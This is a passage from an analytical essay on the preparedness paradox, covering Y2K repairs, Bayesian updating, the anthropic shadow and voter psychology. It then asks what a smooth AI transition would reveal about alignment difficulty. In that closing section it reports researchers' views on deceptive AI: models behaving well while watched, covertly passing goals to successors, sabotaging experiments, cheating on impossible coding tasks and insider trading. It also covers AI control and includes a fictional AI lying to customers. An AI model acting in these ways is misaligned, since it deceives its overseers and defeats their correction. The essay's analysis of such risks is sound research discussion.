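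The joke works because the preventers could give this answer whether or not they had done anything. If rats had appeared, they could have said that the town should have hired more preventers. But their answer may also be true. Arthur mentions some rats in the basement, so the rumour had some basis. The city fathers could have asked to see the dead rats, or sent someone to the next town to find out how it had managed without preventers.

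Y2K repair teams found and corrected thousands of faults, which answers the charge that they had been chasing nothing. It doesn't show that those faults would have caused serious harm if left alone, and it can't justify the money spent checking systems where nobody found a fault.

Some of the arguments defending the Y2K repairs became hard to test. If a prepared country reported few failures, defenders said the repairs had worked. If an unprepared country reported few failures, they said that other people's repairs had protected it, that it had few computers, or that it was hiding its failures. Each of these explanations has some evidence behind it and may be correct. But someone who will accept any of them after any quiet result can never learn that the danger was small. According to Quiggin, a few believers in total collapse even suggested that it had happened and that somebody was hiding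 it from the public.

Sceptics can protect their view in the same way. If nothing fails, they can say there was never a danger. If something does fail, they can blame an ordinary bug or bad design, or say that the system was one of the critical ones everybody agreed to repair. The growing list of systems that Quiggin exempts from fix on failure shows how easily this can happen, even to someone arguing in good faith.

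Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with a convenient explanation that turns up late. The likelihood has to reflect what a person would have expected before the result. Suppose someone who thought Y2K was serious gave only a 10 per cent chance, in December 1999, to patches protecting the unprepared countries. The chance they gave to a quiet January in such a country was

0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 0.28.

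They should update with 0.28, which brings A to about 0.73 and B to 0.25. If they only start to believe in spillover in January and then use 0.70, they have chosen the explanation to fit the result. They can still take spillover into account if they have separate evidence for it. For example, a software company's records might show that it had sent the patch to most of its Italian customers in 1998.

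### What each side should have predicted

Both sides made some predictions in advance, and these deserve more attention than their later explanations. The governments that issued travel warnings expected serious trouble in the unprepared countries, so they plainly weren't counting on spillover to protect those countries. The Pollyannas correctly predicted a quiet January there. A week of power cuts in Italy would have refuted that prediction, so its success is better evidence than anything either side said about the well-prepared countries. But hardly any large bank was unprepared, so the prediction's success is little evidence of what would have happened to a bank that had repaired nothing.

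Official briefings in Britain had also warned of computer failures on 1 January 1999 and on 9 September 1999, when the date 9/9/99 might match a code that some programmers had used for another purpose. Both days passed quietly. Quiggin complains that this didn't change anybody's view of how serious Y2K was, though Anderson, writing in December 1999, was somewhat reassured. A small reduction in concern was probably right. The September fault would have come from a coding habit that had little to do with two-digit subtraction, so its absence was only weak evidence about the rollover.

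People who believed the repairs were necessary should have made their view testable by predicting, before the rollover, which unrepaired systems would fail, how often, and with what consequences. They should also have said where they expected patches to help. If they thought small firms would be safe because they bought packaged software, they should have expected much more trouble in firms that had written their own programs. Finally, they needed to name a result that would change their minds, such as fewer than one in a hundred unprepared firms losing a day's business.

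Sceptics also needed to commit to predictions in advance. They should have listed the critical systems they agreed needed repair, so that they couldn't add to the list after a failure. For all other systems, they should have predicted that unrepaired ones would seldom stop work and that people could fix them cheaply, and said how many expensive failures would prove them wrong. They could have checked some of this before 2000 by setting the clocks forward on a random sample of unrepaired systems. Testing systems that engineers chose because they looked dangerous would have exaggerated how common the faults were.

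People who expected the repairs to fall short had the easiest task, because they only had to predict serious failures in places that had finished their repairs. They made that prediction, and it turned out to be wrong.

### When nobody would be left to notice

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them, which makes a quiet outcome even harder to interpret. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) imagines two civilisations that live with a risk of asteroid impacts. One spends heavily on finding and deflecting asteroids, and judges its policy a success. The other spends nothing, and also judges its policy a success if no asteroid arrives. If one does arrive, nobody is left to judge. A neglectful civilisation that survives will therefore always look back on a quiet past. The essay concludes that we should be very suspicious of neglect that seems to have worked.

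The idea builds on work about the "anthropic shadow", the set of past disasters that we could not observe because they would have prevented us from existing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes us underestimate the risk of such disasters. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a giant volcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that we exist, the probability that it happened is

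PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Survivors would find eruptions in only one period out of eleven, although the real chance is one in two, or 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should put no trust in historical estimates of the chance of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

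The main objection is that survival is itself evidence. Suppose you play Russian roulette with one of two guns, picked at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and live. You could never have observed the other result, but you should still be almost certain you are holding the safer gun. Toby Crisford, who gives this example in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, adds a second round to persuade anyone who disagrees. Keeping the same gun gives a player about an even chance of surviving both rounds. A player who thinks the first round taught them nothing might switch guns, which would reduce that chance to about 1 in 1,000.

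In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas makes the same objection in more detail. Long survival is evidence that dangerous events are rare, but given that we have survived, our record probably contains fewer of them than the true rate would suggest. These two effects cancel out, so the true rate is probably close to the recorded rate.

For example, a record might cover 22 periods and contain two eruptions, a rate of one in eleven, with humanity surviving both. Keeping Q at 0.1, we can compare the hypothesis that the true chance of an eruption in a period is one in eleven with the hypothesis that it is one in two.

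1. Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven.
2. Among survivors, a record with exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the chance is one in two.
3. Dividing 79,000 by 15 leaves odds of about 5,000 to 1 in favour of one in eleven.

We would get the same odds if we tossed a coin 22 times and saw two heads, even though nobody's life would depend on the tosses. The argument for an anthropic shadow uses the second step and leaves out the first.

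Teruji Thomas also imagines Jill, who studies the Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, she would still have been alive to observe it. She has the same record of eruptions as Jack, who lives on Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why they should reach different estimates.

The argument isn't quite settled, because philosophers still disagree about how to reason from their own existence. Some treat it as evidence for whichever hypothesis made it more likely. Others reason as if they were picked at random from a group of observers, so they have to decide who belongs in the group. Crisford found that an anthropic shadow appears if there are many inhabited planets and the group contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history. This is a very specific choice, and it is hard to say what "the same point" would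 mean on another planet. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of group makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough, but this does little to support the anthropic shadow argument, which needs a small group.

When an anthropic shadow does appear, it may be small. In a forum discussion that Rose (2024) started under the title of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden worked through an example with two planets and a 50 per cent chance that the risk was high. An observer who survived the first period should lower that estimate to about 36 per cent under one rule and 39 per cent under the other, whereas a full anthropic shadow would have left it at 50 per cent.

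The advice in *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* can still be right despite this objection, but for a more ordinary reason. If an asteroid that could end a civilisation arrives on average once in a million years, a thousand quiet years are 99.9 per cent likely even with no defences. A quiet millennium is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is zero. Asking other civilisations would also give a biased answer. If the neglectful civilisation asked its neighbours how neglect had turned out for them, only those that had survived could reply, so the replies would understate the risk.

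The anthropic shadow matters little for Y2K. Ćirković and colleagues confine it to dangers that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and whose frequency we estimate mainly from the Earth's own record. Y2K happened once, so it has no frequency, and hardly anyone thought it could kill everybody. Even if every Western government had fallen, as North expected, billions of people would have survived. In the model, Q, the chance that humanity survives the event, would have been almost exactly 1, and the correction disappears when Q is 1. The question is more serious for dangers that could cause extinction, and Ćirković and colleagues include artificial intelligence among them.

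Evidence about Y2K has the usual survivorship problem. A survey of small firms in 2001 would have missed any firm that ignored the fault and went out of business. But researchers could have looked for such firms, because a bankrupt firm leaves creditors and court records.

### Wise precautions and necessary ones

Even if we knew for certain that Y2K would have been harmless without any preparation, preparing for it could still have been wise. Whether a precaution was necessary depends on what would have happened without it, but whether it was wise depends on what it cost and what people could reasonably have believed when they paid for it. Someone who insures a house for forty years and never has a fire did not need the insurance, but was still sensible to buy it.

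The illustrative numbers make the difference clear. With the original priors, and ignoring spillover, the chance of serious trouble without any repairs is

0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.57.

With the repairs, the chance of serious trouble is 1 − 0.684, or about 0.32, which is 25 percentage points lower than without them. The repairs are therefore worth buying if they cost less than a quarter of the loss expected from serious trouble. A quiet January in a country that made no repairs may later raise the probability of A to 0.79, which would mean the repairs were probably unnecessary. That doesn't change whether buying them was a good decision, because the people who ordered them didn't have that result.

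Anderson reasoned this way in July 1998 when he told Cambridge there was a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption. He meant that it probably wouldn't happen, but the risk was high enough to justify a contingency plan. If a breakdown would have cost the university £20 million, it was worth spending up to £1 million to avoid a 5 per cent chance of it, but not £5 million. A real risk can therefore justify a plan without justifying every precaution people take against it.

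Neglect can turn out well in the same way. A programmer called Rhys, replying to Quiggin's retrospective, complained that if you don't prepare and nothing happens, the press will call you "lucky but stupid". He was criticising journalists who find fault whatever anyone does, but the description is sometimes accurate. A bank that never looked at its software in 1999 and had no trouble in January would have deserved it, but a corner shop that could write its receipts by hand would not, because it had little to lose and no good reason to pay a consultant.

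Quiggin argues that much of the spending was unwise even on the evidence people had at the time, which is a stronger charge than saying it proved unnecessary. But he dates that evidence to 1999, by which time most of the American money had already been spent, according to International Data Corporation's figures.

He has one argument that was available earlier. Programs had been getting leap years wrong since the 1960s, and people had repaired them or worked by hand for a while, and hardly anyone outside noticed. This was a good reason to doubt the wilder forecasts in 1997, but a weaker reason for a bank to leave its software alone, because a leap-year error usually affects one or two days, whereas a program that treats 2000 as 1900 will be wrong every day until somebody repairs it.

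As Luis Villa pointed out to John Q., a large organisation in 1997 also could not know whether its old programs contained dangerous faults without looking at them. The search was therefore worth paying for even when it found nothing. By late 1999 engineers had published their results for lifts and many other kinds of equipment, so paying to test another lift of a model already tested was much harder to defend.

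Anderson adjusted his own precautions to fit the evidence. By December 1999, the well at his secluded house had broken, and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.

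## Do people misjudge dangers that were averted?

Most people judge the danger of Y2K by looking back at how little went wrong in January 2000, not by multiplying priors and likelihoods. The preparedness paradox is the claim that this makes the danger seem smaller than it was. Psychologists could test this directly, but very few have. Most of the research that people cite for it concerns related errors, and some of it suggests the opposite.

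### Hindsight, luck and near misses

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that it was more likely than it had seemed beforehand. Fischhoff demonstrated this with short accounts of historical events in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975). Readers who were told that a particular outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, even if it was unlikely or the report was false. They mostly didn't notice the effect, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told.

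FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this experiment and two failures. The successful one, Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people. The report of one of the failures, from 2025, concluded that the original experiment had low replicability.

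If the bias is real, it would make a quiet January 2000 seem inevitable. It could lead defenders of the repairs to feel that the work was bound to succeed, and could just as easily lead sceptics to feel that there was never much to repair. Most people who now say they weren't worried are probably remembering correctly, at least about December 1999, when only 7 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they expected major problems.

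Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported it in 1988 in a series of experiments, the first of which had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated that first experiment with 692 people. Participants in the original judged the same decision with both good and bad results, while those in the replication each saw only one result, which is closer to real life. People again thought better of decisions that had turned out well.

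Outcome bias is hard to reconcile with the preparedness paradox. Y2K turned out well, so outcome bias should make people think better of the repairs than the repairs deserve, but the paradox requires them to think worse. Both can hold only if people look at the quiet January and conclude that the money was wasted. Whether they do probably depends on whether they think the repairs made a difference, which is the question in dispute.

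In a near miss, only chance prevents a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. The manager with the near miss got about the same ratings as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss felt safer and made riskier choices. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a follow-up in which Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. An article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, calls the research "unequivocal", but the leading researchers it names are these same three, and their follow-up is not an independent replication.

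Y2K was a near miss only where luck prevented failures, so a bank that repaired its ledgers did not have one. A firm that ignored its software and had no trouble may have been lucky, or its software may have been harmless. People who overlook luck may overlook repairs just as easily, but the near-miss experiments did not test that.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. They separately estimated that a 1 per cent rise in relief spending nationwide, about $122 million, would win about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning,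 had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. Increasing it by 1 per cent over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the following cycle by about 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million. The saving per dollar was therefore

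49.4 / 6.7 ≈ $7.40.

Including later years and allowing for interest and wear raises the total to about $15. Both figures are rough, and the standard error of the first implies a 95 per cent range of about $1.60 to $13. They are also averages, so if governments had already paid for the most urgent projects, the next project would save less.

One possible explanation is that voters cannot see what a disaster would have done without the preparation. That is close to the preparedness paradox, but Healy and Malhotra did not test it separately. They found some support for a different explanation, that voters like direct payments. Voters rewarded relief that went to individuals, but not relief that paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Voters can prefer direct payments without misjudging any danger.

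*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the main challenge to the idea that voters do not value prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent would do the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. Voters had also approved nine of the eleven state referendums on disaster prevention that the researchers found (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects. An earlier survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief.

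Both sets of results can be right. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had spent, but real voters hear a lot about relief after a hurricane and very little about a new flood wall. Voters may want prevention but not know who paid for it. Neither study measured what people thought of a danger after preparation had averted it.

### Direct tests

Few experiments have tested this. The psychologists Kominsky, Reardon and Bonawitz could find no earlier research on how ordinary people decide that a precaution was an overreaction, according to their essay for the SSRC (2021), an American social science council. They ran their own experiments, reported in *If it works we didn’t need it* (2021), and gave American participants two stories. In one, a town with a dam that might fail carried out a costly construction project that displaced half the residents. In the other, a power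 company cut off electricity during the hottest weeks to avoid starting wildfires. Participants rated each precaution before and after learning the outcome, on a scale from 0 (not enough) to 100 (a complete overreaction), with 50 meaning appropriate.

The second experiment had 321 participants and produced these averages:

| When participants gave the rating | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Before the outcome, when the risk was low | 71.1 |
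| Before the outcome, when the risk was high | 58.4 |
| After the precaution succeeded | 56.9 |
| After the disaster happened anyway | 42.0 |

People rated a precaution about 15 points more excessive when it succeeded than when it failed. Kominsky and colleagues concluded that when a precaution works, people think it was an overreaction. But people already thought the precaution was excessive before they knew the outcome, and after a success their average rating fell from about 65 to 57. It should have risen if the quiet outcome had misled them. The psychologists' explanation is that people seldom imagine bad outcomes unless something forces them to, which would make precautions unpopular even before the outcome is known.

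A rating above 50 is not necessarily a mistake either, since displacing half a town to avoid a small risk may be an overreaction. The researchers also excluded 32 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 49 per cent in the second for failing checks on whether they had understood the stories. The remaining participants were probably more careful than the average newspaper reader.

In the first experiment, which had 320 participants, people were generally less inclined to call the precaution an overreaction when the story explained exactly how it had prevented the disaster. The public rarely got such an explanation of Y2K, because the repairs were inside programs that only a few programmers read.

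Studies of the COVID-19 pandemic come close to testing this. In January 2021 the same psychologists surveyed 450 Americans. The worse respondents thought the pandemic had been, the less they saw the public health measures as an overreaction. Those who did see them that way were more likely to admit breaking the rules. But the survey took place during one of the worst peaks of the pandemic, so respondents were not judging an averted danger. The University of Cologne describes an experiment from spring 2020 in which almost 5,500 Americans saw the course of an imaginary outbreak. They became less afraid when the measures brought infections down. That is a sensible reaction to a falling risk, and people can react that way and still believe the measures were essential.

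*Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) goes much further, calling the effect the "prevention paradox" and describing it as structurally inevitable. It argues for this but doesn't test it, and the falling ratings in the dam and wildfire experiment count against the claim. It also recommends telling people that the absence of illness is a sign that the measures worked, but officials could say the same after a measure that did nothing, as the rat preventers did.

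### Reasoning from the unprepared

A person who calls Y2K overblown may not be making a mistake. They may have noticed that Italy and thousands of small firms did much less to prepare and fared just as well. That is a reasonable argument, even if the benefits they got from others' repairs weaken it.

Ordinary people do reason in this way. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *Calculated Comparisons*, told 240 people about an imaginary virus in five regions. Hawaii adopted a policy against it, and cases there began to fall at once. The other four regions, two American states and two islands outside the United States, had no policy. Cases kept rising in one pair and fell in the other. Some participants read that scientists expected the virus to behave alike in all American states, and others read that scientists expected it to behave alike on all islands. Participants were more likely to credit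 the policy when cases had risen, rather than fallen, in the pair that scientists considered similar to Hawaii.

In a second study, with another 240 people, participants who had to argue for or against a policy picked the comparison that suited their side. In arguments about Y2K, a sceptic can likewise cite Italy, and a defender can cite the screening error at Sheffield. Each comparison is informative, but a listener who hears only one may reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion.

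The polls on Y2K do not show whether people reasoned well or were biased, because they did not measure what people thought would have happened if nobody had done anything. Gallup measured what people expected to happen while repairs were under way. YouGov asked many years later how much disruption there had been, and the 52 per cent who answered "none at all" were nearly right. Koskinen could have given almost the same answer while believing that the repairs saved the banking system.

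In a better poll, the same people would have answered that question in December 1999 and again a few months later. Some drop in concern would have been justified. With the illustrative priors used earlier, a quiet rollover should lower the probability that Y2K was serious from 70 to 57 per cent, and good evidence from unprepared countries should lower it further. Only a larger drop than the evidence warranted would suggest bias.

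### The people who did the work

The opposite error is to overrate what one's own work prevented. A programmer who corrected 500 date faults never saw the program run without the corrections, and so cannot know how many of the faults mattered. Programmers would naturally tend to count each one as a failure avoided. Consultants and officials also had reputations to protect, and people don't like to think they spent two years on unnecessary work.

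There seems to be no good study of this error among people who worked on Y2K. The nearest evidence concerns memories of the pandemic. *Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which Germans rated the risk of COVID-19 in 2020 and tried to recall their ratings at the end of 2022. Vaccinated people tended to remember their ratings as higher than they had been, and unvaccinated people tended to remember theirs as lower. The distortion was strongest among people who considered their vaccination status an important part of their identity. In a follow-up, paying people a substantial amount for accurate answers reduced the distortion, so forgetfulness was not the whole explanation. People with more distorted memories also held more extreme opinions, favourable or unfavourable, of how politicians had acted.

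The study was about vaccination rather than software repair, and it measured remembered fear, not beliefs about what the vaccine had prevented. Even so, people's memories of Y2K are probably distorted in similar ways. Someone who spent 1999 repairing a bank's software may now remember being more frightened than they were, and a sceptic may remember being more certain than they were that nothing would happen.

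This is a reason to discount the veterans' testimony somewhat, but not to ignore it. They had a motive to exaggerate, but they had also read the code, which hardly any of their critics had. Their opinions are more useful on specific points, such as whether a particular fault would have stopped a payment system, than on whether the whole effort was worth the money. Documents from before the rollover, such as Anderson's audit, are more reliable than either side's recollections.

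## What would a smooth AI transition show about how hard alignment was?

Most of the argument about Y2K began after everyone knew the result, but people can still write down in advance what they expect from AI, and many researchers have.

### How hard do researchers think alignment is?

In 2023, Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be. It runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) expanded the scale to ten steps, but researchers still use Olah's version to explain how hard they think alignment is.

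The scale mostly measures the effort needed, but effort is a poor measure of difficulty near the hard end. Rough estimates, made with the help of language models, put the work on steam-engine safety between 1700 and 1900 at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and all rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme at about 3.5 million. Mathematicians have so far spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP. It is hard because few people can work on it usefully and the answer may need an idea nobody has had yet, so money would not help much.

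The same kind of estimate puts the work on AI safety, up to early 2026, at about 10,000 person-years, though anything from 3,600 to 27,000 is plausible. If that was between 10 and 20 per cent of the job, the whole job would take between

10,000 / 0.20 = 50,000 and 10,000 / 0.10 = 100,000 person-years.

That is more than steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo. But the 10 to 20 per cent is itself a guess about how hard the rest will be, which is most of what the calculation is meant to estimate. Someone who thinks today's methods will fail on superhuman systems would put the share close to zero.

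Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety in December 2025, puts alignment near the easy end of the scale. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), he observes that as companies train models harder, the models mostly get better at doing what their developers intend. He thinks models learn what people mean by good behaviour from the human writing they train on, so developers only have to bring it out. He also cites an Apollo Research experiment in which an AI trading agent, under pressure to make money, bought shares on an illegal tip. When the instructions strongly discouraged such trades, the agent almost never made them.

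Models may behave well only because they are too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. Garriga-Alonso replies that weak models would also be bad at hiding their plans, and that nobody reading their written reasoning has caught one plotting to take over. Some readers thought he was too generous. One pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had cheated on 35 per cent of impossible programming tasks, even though it had been instructed to say if a task was impossible.

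Garriga-Alonso's "by default" includes the alignment work that companies were already doing. In a discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, he wrote that "If we literally all quit now we'd be in terrible shape". He wanted Anthropic's researchers to carry on and most other people to work on something else.

*Alignment By Default* had used the phrase earlier and more pessimistically, giving only about a 10 per cent chance that AI would turn out aligned if researchers just kept doing whatever seemed to work. Rohin Shah was much more hopeful. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gave a roughly 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further help from longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. He was hopeful partly because he expected AI to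 develop gradually, so that researchers could correct faults as they appeared. By December 2025 Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had seen no compelling argument that AI would cause catastrophe by default, but enough suggestive ones to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned. He still thinks the problem could be as hard as the Apollo program, because developers have not yet reached the hard parts. Overseers can correct a model when they can read what it did and see what was wrong, but this stops working once the model does things they cannot understand.

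Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks, such as running a company. A model does well at these by gathering money and influence, so enough of this training may produce a model with long-term goals of its own. Such a model has a reason to behave well while developers are watching, because otherwise they would change its goals. If it always behaves well in training, rewarding only results won't correct those goals. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave this route a 20 to 25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

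Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more optimistic but makes a similar distinction in *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. He plans to build a system that is as good as people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it, then have it work out how to align anything smarter. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) is less optimistic even about current models, arguing that they barely seem to try at tasks whose results are very hard to check.

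*AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known case for pessimism, does not claim that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky thinks people might find simple methods that work if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have only one critical try.

It may also be impossible to know the difficulty in advance, and people may succeed without being very competent. They might use leaky safeguards and make foolish decisions, but be lucky in what their models learn. They might also do everything well and still fail. On this view, extra effort improves the odds but doesn't guarantee success. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks effort matters a great deal, and calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try" in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026).

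### Applying the three hypotheses

The three Y2K hypotheses also apply to alignment. The alignment problem might be harmless if left alone (A), serious but solved (B), or too hard for the effort people made (C). A smooth transition would be strong evidence against C but would barely change the relative odds of A and B, as was true of the quiet January of 2000.

Few of these researchers believe A. Garriga-Alonso believes something close to B, with an effort about the size of 2025's. Hubinger thinks the same effort has worked so far but may not be enough later, so his view falls between B and C. After a smooth transition, Garriga-Alonso could say that alignment was easy, and Hubinger could say that people did the hard work in time.

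A record of how much work went into alignment would help to show whether the problem was easy or was hard and took a lot of work to solve. If alignment is a problem the size of Apollo and needs 3 million person-years, people who put in 50,000 will probably fail. A smooth transition after 50,000 person-years would therefore be good evidence that the problem was smaller than that. A smooth transition after 5 million would be no evidence about whether 50,000 would have been enough. A smooth transition can set a rough upper limit on the effort needed, but the limit is only informative if the effort was small.

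This effort will be hard to count, because AI systems now do some of it. Leike reports that Claude went from writing little of his team's research code at the beginning of 2025 to writing almost all of it. If thousands of copies of a model do most of the later research, counting person-years will make alignment look easier than it was. Y2K had a milder version of this problem, because automated tools made the same repair cheaper in 1999 than in 1996.

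A smooth transition would also be weaker evidence against C if failures could stay hidden. Hubinger describes how this might happen. A misaligned model that is too weak to take over could still help design its successor. If it secretly passed its own goals on to the successor, a more capable model could attempt the takeover later, and everything would look normal until then.

Suppose this possibility raises the chance of several quiet years under C from 0.10 to 0.60. With the same illustrative priors as before,

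A: 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294

B: 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.360

C: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.180.

The posteriors are about 0.35, 0.43 and 0.22. The probability that the problem was too hard falls only from 30 to 22 per cent, whereas with the original numbers it fell to 4. Whether 0.60 is reasonable depends on how good people are at catching such a model. Garriga-Alonso expects other models to detect it by reading its reasoning and examining its internal workings. Hubinger doubts that much sabotage would appear in the written reasoning, since a model could spoil an experiment by reversing a sign.

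A quiet period is even weaker evidence about how hard alignment was if the AI systems of the time could not have done great harm. Watching a bank's software run in 1985 did not show whether it could handle the year 2000. People may disagree for years about whether AI has become capable enough for its good behaviour to count as evidence. Those who expected trouble will be tempted to keep raising the threshold, so they should say now which abilities would make a quiet year informative.

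A transition could also go smoothly without alignment being solved if people monitored misaligned systems closely and limited their access enough to prevent a catastrophe. This approach is known as AI control, and Shah told Wiblin that his company would probably use arguments based on it to show, in the medium term, that its Gemini models were safe to use internally. If control were the main reason a transition went smoothly, the outcome would show that people can manage imperfectly aligned systems, but it would be little evidence about whether they can align them.

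A catastrophe would be hard to interpret too. It would almost rule out A, but it would not prove that alignment was difficult. In the fairground example, one mechanic can tighten a dangerous bolt in five minutes, but the ride still crashes if nobody sends for the mechanic. A company afraid of losing to a competitor might skip safety work that was cheap and well understood. Hubinger accepts that people could fail even if alignment is only as hard as the steam engine, and says this would be particularly embarrassing. Stuart Russell, an AI professor quoted in Transformer, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. After a disaster, investigators would need to find out whether the developers had used the methods they already had, because the disaster would be evidence of difficulty if those methods had been used and failed, but mostly evidence of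 neglect if they had not been used.

### Without which effort?

Anyone who says that AI would have been fine without the effort has to say which effort they mean. They might mean all alignment training, or only the training that companies would not need in order to sell a product. Or they might mean that AI would have been fine even if nobody had ever worried about an AI catastrophe.

Without any alignment training, a language model predicts how text will continue. Hubinger now gives only a 1 to 5 per cent chance that training for prediction alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. But a text predictor is a poor guide to the AI people would use, because hardly any customers want one. A user could ask it to predict what a clever agent would do next, and developers have strong reasons to train it to act as an agent. AI with no alignment training is therefore an unrealistic comparison,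 a little like Y2K with banks that had never employed programmers.

Companies would do some alignment work just to make money. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has performed well on less important ones.

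This is a good reason to expect companies to fix faults their customers notice, but a weaker reason to expect them to fix faults that appear only when a system has much more power, or that harm people other than their customers. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast car crashes, which people can blame on the manufacturer, with the harm done by social media, which is hard to trace to any one product. They say market pressure has arguably not been enough for social media. If commercial work alone would have produced a smooth transition, the extra safety work was unnecessary, but alignment still took effort.

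A world in which nobody worried about catastrophe would differ from ours in many other ways. In one fictional history of how it could differ, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist, and language models arrive in 2025 as a cheap service for help desks and purchasing departments. Few companies pay to train them on human preferences. A telephone company's AI learns to close complaints by falsely telling customers that an engineer has already visited, and firms respond to such incidents by adding dashboards. Progress is slower at first but speeds up when companies discover what larger models can do. By the time anyone thinks safety is urgent, companies have handed over much of their decision-making to AI.

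The story is invented and is not evidence that things would have gone badly. Someone else could write one in which the same companies discover the same training methods because their products need them. But it shows why this untreated case is hard to reconstruct. With Y2K, one can imagine removing the repairs and leaving everything else as it was. The people who worried about AI also founded companies, sped up research and influenced which methods became standard, so removing them changes the danger as well as the precautions.

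Published forecasts assume different amounts of effort, which makes them difficult to compare.

| Forecast | Estimate | Effort it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019 | About 90 per cent that AI working against people does not cause extinction | No further help from longtermists, but AI researchers correct faults |
| *Alignment By Default* | About 10 per cent that AI is aligned | Researchers continue as they were |
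| David Dalrymple, January 2026 | 5 to 8 per cent that AI causes extinction | No further progress on alignment |
| Greenblatt | 7 per cent existential risk from misalignment | International coordination and heavy investment in safety |

Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had previously put the chance of extinction at 40 to 50 per cent. His new figure is close to Greenblatt's, but Dalrymple thinks the risk would be that low even if alignment research made no more progress, while Greenblatt thinks getting it that low would take a very large effort. A smooth transition would favour Dalrymple's forecast only if it followed little further effort, because one that followed a large effort would fit both forecasts.

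### How far does the comparison with Y2K go?

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats Y2K as a success that people working on AI should hope to repeat, and contrasts it with the world's poor response to COVID-19. Its author works on programming tools and had learned from someone who built Y2K repair software. The post draws heavily on Martyn Thomas and accepts his list of failures, including the 15 reactor shutdowns that official reports do not support. Its account of what made Y2K manageable is more useful, because alignment lacks most of those advantages.

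Programmers knew what a correct Y2K repair would do, and anyone could check whether it worked. Nobody yet has an agreed method for aligning AI systems smarter than their overseers, or a reliable way to check whether a method worked. This should make C more plausible at the start than it was for Y2K, where the main danger was running out of time. It also makes a smooth outcome harder to explain afterwards. A bank could list the faults it had corrected, but an AI company may know only that it changed the training and the model behaved better.

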